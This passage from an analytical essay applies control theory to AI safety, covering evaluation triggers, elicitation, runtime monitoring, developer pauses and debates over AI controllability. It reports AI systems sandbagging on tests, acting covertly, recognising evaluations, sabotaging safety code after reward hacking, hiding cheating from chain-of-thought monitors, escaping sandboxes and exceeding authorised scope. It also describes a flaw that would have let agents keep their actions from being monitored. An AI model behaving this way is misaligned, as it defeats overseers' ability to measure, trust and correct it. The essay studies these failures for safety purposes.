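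A developer knows before training whether a system will use four times as much compute, but it has to test the system to learn whether it is significantly more capable. The new triggers therefore depend on the measurements they are supposed to prompt, but they can cover gains that a compute multiple would miss. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its systems "sometimes without major new training runs", which is why it wanted tests it could run more often.

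OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for a new assessment when the company changes what it deploys, for example by releasing a new frontier system, adding a significant feature such as letting users fine-tune the system, or issuing an update with unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly calls for another assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

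The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Developers of the most capable systems who sign its safety chapter must update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to believe that their safety justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computation at the time of use, all of which can raise capability after release. For their most capable systems, developers must also update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable system will follow within a month. The Code also calls for lighter tests at trigger points that each developer sets in advance. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reassess its reports every six months under these rules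 and to revise them when new integrations increase risk.

A later OpenAI proposal resembles gain scheduling, with a capability score in place of airspeed. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a system predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score. Perplexity would not detect gains from new tools or a larger token budget, because these leave the underlying system unchanged. OpenAI suggests combining it with other tests.

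### Do tests bring out what a system can do?

Even a timely test gives only a lower limit on capability. Elicitation means bringing out what an AI system can do during a test, and researchers check how well it works by hiding a known capability and trying to recover it. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained some systems to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They made others whose internal representations break down on the protected task without the password. On multiple-choice questions, combining prompting techniques recovered the hidden ability in both kinds. In code generation, only fine-tuning, a short period of additional training, recovered it in the second kind.

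AISI ran a blind version of this experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five systems, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. A blue team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers, partly because some of them imitated a weaker system convincingly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest systems too, so an improvement did not prove that a system had been sandbagging. These gains also show that ordinary testing can underestimate an honest system.

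Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can copy a system and retrain the copy without changing the original, so they can run experiments that have lasting effects on the copy. The method still needs a correct demonstration, which testers may not have for a task that no person can do. The copy also has to stay contained. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier systems would stop when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they run. A newer system often kept trying and also looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

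Test results are harder to interpret when AI systems can tell they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked AI systems which were which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real case, the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Recognising a test when asked does not show that a system behaves differently because of it.

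In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against covert action, such as withholding information or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained systems also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert action was less frequent when that reasoning was present and more frequent when the researchers removed it, so part of the measured improvement may exist only in tests.

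One possible fix is to suppress a system's awareness that it is being tested. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a system to write Python code in a particular style when it believed it was being tested. Changing its internal activity along a direction associated with being tested made it behave as it would in deployment, even when the prompt indicated a test. The researchers could check this result because they had planted the behaviour. When a system has learned to recognise tests on its own, nobody knows what the correct result should look like.

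### Watching a system while it runs

Monitoring gives a developer data from ordinary operation as well as from tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that inspect the AI system's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read its actions and available reasoning. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert has the highest priority and staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a central control can then stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds.

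At these limits, the loop takes about an hour, so as a rough yardstick, the two-doublings guarantee for sampled-data feedback covers only departures that take longer than about 30 minutes to double. Alerts can be faster in practice. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a system in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

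OpenAI also replayed the records of its July incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

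Monitoring also works only where it is applied. Before the summer, OpenAI monitored mainly the runs it considered riskiest, not all training and use involving tools. OpenAI's November policy, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), extends monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools and to most other settings. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

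### Correcting a system during training

Researchers can also monitor a trait as it develops in training and counteract it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, asked a system the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or not to. The difference between its average internal activity in the two cases is a direction, or vector, for flattery. When the researchers then fine-tuned systems on different datasets, movement along such a vector correlated with the later strength of the trait at between 0.76 and 0.97, so they could measure the shift from internal activity as well as from answers.

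Subtracting the vector while the system answered questions weakened the trait but also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. Because the added vector already supplied the trait, the training data put less pressure on the system to develop it, and the researchers removed the vector afterwards. They tested this on two systems of seven and eight billion parameters, mainly with three traits: flattery, malice and making up facts. Someone must name the trait in advance, so the method cannot detect one that nobody has thought of.

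In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a system information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real Anthropic training environments. As it learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, and it sabotaged code for a safety-research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Tests that resembled the safety training would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

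Telling the system during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced misalignment beyond the cheating itself by 75% to 90%, even though the system still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

Correcting an AI system can also make the sensor that measures it less reliable. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a monitor that read a system's chain of thought, its written reasoning, caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the system's actions. When training also penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, the system learned to keep cheating without stating its intention. OpenAI now tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment.

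### Slowing the plant so that measurement can catch up

If measurement and correction are too slow, a developer can slow the growth instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026.

| Developer and time | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest systems meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable systems | 11 days |
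| OpenAI, from October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next system | At least six weeks |

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its system Astra might have reached its framework's Critical level for cyber attacks, a level that requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It immediately extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had shown that Astra did meet the threshold. By then OpenAI had been acting on the possibility for 25 days, as a cautious controller would.

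OpenAI had not prepared its whole response to Critical capabilities in advance. When its Preparedness Framework appeared in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised it for leaving that response unspecified. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already near or past the Critical level.

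The September pause followed the network misconfiguration incident. OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. The pause improved containment, but it did not necessarily improve OpenAI's knowledge of what its systems can do. By contrast, test results stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September, the system did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

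Anthropic paused pretraining, the long first stage in which a system learns to predict text, without an incident having prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced systems, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

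TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. But it accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released two new systems on 9 November. Delaying pretraining therefore held back one source of growth while others continued.

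The same essay introduced a rule that targets the feedback from one generation to the next. For 14 days after training a system that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later systems more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. If a new generation arrived every 100 days and its builders relied on the previous one throughout, the rule would lengthen each cycle by at most 14%.

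The pauses were short compared with the growth they were meant to slow. Even if a pause stopped all growth, six weeks would prevent a 39% rise in time horizons at METR's fastest rate, and 11 days would prevent a 9% rise. Competition limits how long a developer is willing to wait. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

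Anthropic's written commitments have the same limit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next capability level. The current version still allows Anthropic to pause whenever it chooses, but commits it to delay only in certain cases. One such case is when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable systems, and the commitment then lasts only while the company believes the lead is significant.

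## Do these results show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

The theorems do not show that advanced AI is uncontrollable, and they do not show that feedback can handle it. Each one concerns a particular class of plant, and nobody has established whether any AI system belongs to one of those classes. The argument from changing capabilities to uncontrollability runs as follows:

1. A controller can control a plant only if it has a valid fitted model of it.
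2. AI systems gain capabilities faster than anyone can refit the models of them.
3. Therefore, nobody can control AI systems that keep gaining capabilities.

Hardly anyone defends this whole argument in a single work. The main authors who conclude that advanced AI cannot be controlled base that conclusion more on its intelligence, its complexity or the passage of centuries than on its speed.

### Who holds which premise

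Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for the conclusion at greatest length. The first version of his paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), already claimed that "advanced AI can't be fully controlled". *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later work. Yampolskiy supports something like the first premise with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He adds that people cannot model superintelligent systems. This claim is about the systems' intelligence, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence that had stopped changing.

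Yampolskiy's own proof is about orders. Under what he calls explicit control, an AI system does exactly what a person says, so a self-driving car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. If the person orders it to disobey, it violates the order whatever it does. Under delegated control, the system acts on its own judgement of what people would want, so people are no longer in control. He describes the types in between as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. A reader of the online summary *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, objected that it doesn't support the claim that nothing between the extremes can work. The objection is fair. A contradictory order doesn't show that a system is uncontrollable, since it would also defeat a thermostat.

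His conclusion also depends on a very demanding standard of safety. He accepts that a compromise between capability and control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, but holds that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview, with the premise that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But failure is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 0.1% and falls by 5% each year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%.

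Remmelt Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry also base their argument on the long term. *Limits to Control*, a page that defines the terms of their research field, defines fully autonomous AI as AI that keeps learning and maintains itself without people, and "long term" as hundreds of years in practice. To control such a system, a controller has to detect, model and simulate its effects and then correct them. *The convergent dynamic we missed* summarises the argument that this fails because control methods can constrain only a small part of the system's effects on its surroundings. Some of the remaining effects help the machinery to survive and spread, and over time they shift the environment towards conditions that the machinery needs, which differ from those that people need. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, calls any external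 alignment of such systems "strictly impossible" in the long term.

In control terms, this is a claim about unmodelled dynamics that reinforce themselves. Unmonitored effects are harmless if they die out, so the argument depends on selection, which favours effects that persist. Selection is a real mechanism, as drug-resistant tumours show, but the argument includes no estimate of how fast the harmful effects grow or how much a controller could correct. In the discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem*, a critic says that the arguments support at most "practical unsolvability, not absolute in-principle logical unsolvability", and points out that AI is developing while it still depends on people, who can build in the restraint that evolution did not provide. Ellen replies that these constraints would have to hold even after the machinery becomes self-sufficient and modifies itself, and that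 practical unsolvability would be enough reason to restrict development.

The second premise appears most directly in *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which describes a conflict between an AI system's ability to evolve and the lag in controlling it. This conflict may leave people with "retrospective recognition rather than real-time control". The paper presents this as a challenge for the design of human control and does not measure how fast AI evolves or how fast control responds. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, which announced a meeting of Yampolskiy, Landry, Ellen and others in June 2025, says that people's ability to keep enough control over increasingly autonomous AI is "no longer a given", but treats it as a hypothesis to investigate. One listed talk, by Anders Sandberg, asked whether any of the theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything".

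### The case for feedback

Those who expect feedback to work argue that no realistic precision in setting a system's aims before it starts improving itself is enough, because small errors can grow. If a deviation grows by 20% per step, an initial error of 0.001 exceeds 9 after 50 steps. With feedback, the starting error hardly matters, because the controller corrects deviations as they appear.

Feedback also works with crude models, and a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls. A thermostat holds a room's temperature without a model of how air circulates. AI developers have further advantages over a doctor or a pilot because they can read every weight and internal activation of an AI system, retrain it, and pause between rounds of improvement for as long as their tests take. If the system starts close to the behaviour they want, small corrections may keep it in a region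 where its responses are simple and predictable.

The argument that advanced AI can be controlled depends on having sensors that detect most kinds of misalignment, and actuators, such as fine-tuning or changes to internal activity, that reliably move the system in the intended direction. Developers must also define a target well enough to measure departures from it, and the control loop has to run faster than the system changes. Current tests and training methods meet these conditions only partly.

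An earlier proposal, *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, assumes that a general AI's aims may well change during its lifetime and recommends designing a rule that guides them towards an equilibrium. Whether the aims settle there depends on how strongly they respond to correction, as in the scalar example of joint adaptation.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that alignment research should adopt formal control theory because evaluations and red-teaming give evidence about specific systems but seldom guarantees that generalise. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware to governance, so that researchers can state where each control acts and how controls interact. To the objection that AI systems are too complex for such methods, he replies that stochastic control can quantify uncertainty even where it cannot remove it. His illustration links training to behaviour:

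w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the vector of the AI system's weights, u is the training update, y is a measured safety score, and ξ and v are noise. The vector c, which Perrier assumes is known, describes how the weights affect the score.

A toy model with only one weight illustrates what the optimistic case needs. At each step, the developer corrects a fraction g of the estimated error, using an estimate ĉ of c. The error then changes by a factor of 1 − gc/ĉ per step, so the loop is stable if gc/ĉ lies between 0 and 2. With g = 1, c can rise to almost twice its estimated value, and with g = 0.1, to almost 20 times that value. Slow correction works here because the weight stays where training leaves it, apart from noise. But if c changes sign, every correction makes the error larger.

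With many weights, the score y depends only on the combination of weights given by c. Training noise accumulates in every other direction, where changes do not affect y. These changes are harmless as long as behaviour does not depend on them, but a gain in capability can change which weights affect behaviour.

### How crude can a model be?

The first premise is false if "valid" means detailed. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not support it, because the theorem applies only to regulators that are as successful as possible, and its "model" can be very simple. The regulator's response only has to be a function of the system's state. The rule u = −2.4x from the earlier examples meets that requirement with a single number, and it stabilises a range of plants.

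Yampolskiy also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety. If disturbances can push a plant in eight ways and a controller has only two responses, it can at best reduce the outcomes to four (assuming that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes). The law counts only the disturbances that matter, so an enormously complex plant can still need few responses. But it is a reason not to rely on a fixed list of responses when a plant keeps acquiring new ways to depart from its target. Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's point that a regulator that sees only the error can never be perfectly efficient, because reducing the error removes the information it works from. For the same reason, good control makes the plant's parameters harder to estimate. In the scalar plant, though, the only error that control cannot avoid is the latest noise.

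The designer of a feedback controller needs to know the sign and rough size of the control's effect, b. A fixed gain k stabilises the scalar plant if a − bk is between −1 and 1, so b must be between (a − 1)/k and (a + 1)/k. The upper limit is therefore (a + 1)/(a − 1) times the lower limit, whatever gain the designer picks. In the table, a is the factor by which an uncorrected departure grows between one correction and the next.

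| Growth factor between corrections | Largest permitted b divided by smallest |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 |

A developer who makes a correction after every 10% of growth can misjudge its strength by a factor of more than four in either direction and still keep control. If the developer waits for two doublings between corrections, an error of 30% is enough to lose control. A controller that learns the strength of its corrections, b, can cope with a wider range of values, provided that b stays constant long enough for the controller to learn it.

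For AI systems, the evidence is mixed on whether developers can know the sign of b, the direction in which an intervention changes behavior. When OpenAI penalized reasoning that its monitor flagged, the monitor detected less cheating, but much of the cheating continued. Developers who relied on the monitor alone would then believe they knew the sign of b. By contrast, movement along persona vectors during fine-tuning predicted the strength of a trait well, at least in two small models.

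A system that stays near its target may not stay simple, because keeping the state small does not keep the parameters from changing. Rohrs's simulation and the bursting phenomenon also showed that a control loop can appear to work well until just before it fails. With many coupled dimensions, the growth factor up to which control is guaranteed despite unknown dynamics falls towards 1, so simple controllers can handle less unknown growth in large systems than thermostats suggest.

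### Which speed matters?

If control needs only the sign and rough size of a correction's effect, the second premise must be that these change faster than developers can remeasure them. Time horizons and capability indices do not measure how fast a correction's effect changes, since training could remain just as effective on a system whose time horizon has doubled.

As an illustration, suppose that each new generation makes a correction 5% weaker and that the developer has chosen the gain k so that b starts in the middle of its permitted range on a logarithmic scale. If departures double between corrections, k still works after ten generations. If they quadruple, it works for only four. Refitting k within that time keeps the loop stable. But if b suddenly changed sign, k would stop working immediately, even if capabilities had grown slowly on average.

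Pausing helps because stored weights, unlike a tumour, do not change while developers test them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that alignment cannot be verified in general, but it treats stalling as the remedy for the barrier that comes from change over time. It identifies two other barriers that remain: some properties are undecidable for a sufficiently general system, and a verifier sees only a limited part of the system's behaviour. A pause gives developers time, but they still need tests that reveal what the system can do.

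A developer's pause also does not stop all capability gains. Its released systems can still gain tools and memory while it holds back the next one, and competitors keep training. A mostly aligned system might accept being paused, but developers need the pause most when they doubt the system's alignment.

Pausing to test between training steps does not limit how much capability the next step adds, because developers can choose the amount of training but not the gain it produces.

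### What a loss of guarantee means

The theorems do not show that an AI system cannot be controlled, even if it belongs to a class for which feedback has no guarantee. Xie and Guo's limit describes the worst plants in a class, so applying it to an AI system requires showing that the system behaves like one of them. An AI system that anticipated its controller could deliberately behave that way. This is a reason for concern, but it does not come from the theorem.

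The uncertainty threshold principle and Guo's version for switching parameters are stronger because they can rule out every controller for a given plant. But they depend on statistics of the plant's parameters that nobody has estimated for an AI system. An estimate above the limit would be direct evidence that advanced AI cannot be controlled, at least in the mean-square sense, while an estimate well below it would support the case for feedback only as long as those statistics stayed the same.

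Other impossibility results concern something more demanding than control. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. The scalar plant cannot be controlled in that sense either, because the noise arrives after the controller has chosen its input. In control theory, a plant is "controllable" if inputs can drive it to any state, which is more than safety requires. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) claims to prove that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even when its final goals are known. A controller needs to predict only how far its input will move the measured departure.

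Under Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, no single test can decide a nontrivial property of behaviour for all programs. Developers do not have to test all programs, since they choose what to build. Yampolskiy answers that they will probably not choose with safety in mind. He compares about 100 attendees at a safety workshop with 10,000 at the main machine-learning conference, assumes that the safety researchers are ten times as productive, and arrives at a 9% chance that safety researchers build the first general AI. This is a crude estimate about institutions. Even a careless developer produces a particular system, and Rice's theorem does not rule out establishing a property of that system.

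Yampolskiy is right that nobody has published a proof that the control problem is solvable, and he puts the burden of proof on those who say it is. Who should carry that burden depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. A developer facing a possible catastrophe can reasonably demand evidence of control before proceeding, even without believing that control is impossible.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Besides setting goals, the controlling system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety in its responses to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals agree sufficiently. On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on whose goals are at stake. A company could control its AI system while the people affected by that system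 lose control of something they care about. People could also keep control of their food supply without directing every AI system involved in it. The paper also concludes that AI far below superintelligence can cause some loss of control. The three-step argument treats control as all or nothing, so it does not cover these partial losses, which could occur even if the argument's conclusion is false.

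### Does limiting the system avoid the need for a model?

A developer can also limit what an AI system is able to do, whatever it has learned. If a system can take at most 1,000 actions a day and no action can cause more than one unit of harm, daily harm cannot exceed 1,000 units. The developer can know this without fitting a model of the system's reasoning.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues for this kind of boundary whether a system improves quickly or slowly. If it improves quickly, operators cannot reduce its intelligence faster than it grows, so containment has to be in place beforehand. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, boundaries on its control and knowledge can also take effect. On this view, the second premise of the uncontrollability argument is a reason to build the limits early. The paper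 supports its position with a simulation that omits competitive races and is not an empirical model of deployed systems. The paper also acknowledges that a system can get around physical limits by manipulating people.

The limits also depend on models. The bound of 1,000 units is valid only if one action cannot do more than one unit of harm, which depends on the system's capabilities and on the surrounding software and people. Safe-set methods, which block any input that could lead out of a known safe region, need a bound on how fast the plant's state can change. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, so its designers had a wrong model of what it would contain. This kind of model is still easier to check than a model of an AI system's aims, because engineers can inspect a network connection and cut it.

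Such limits sacrifice more useful work as capabilities grow. If the maximum harm from one action doubles, the developer has to halve the number of actions to keep the same bound on total harm. If the useful work per action has also doubled, the system does no more useful work than before. The developer must either forgo the gains or accept a higher bound, unless it finds permissions that allow useful actions and exclude harmful ones. Yampolskiy expects such restrictions to be temporary at best, though his own compromise between capability and control relies on giving up some capability.

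Formal proof could replace estimates of harm, but it also has limits. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every policy-compliant behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. A developer that allows only certified behaviour would therefore eventually have to reject some safe behaviour. Hasan recommends supplying a proof with each case, so that a checker only has to confirm the proof and not find it, but someone still has to produce the proof and state the policy it covers.
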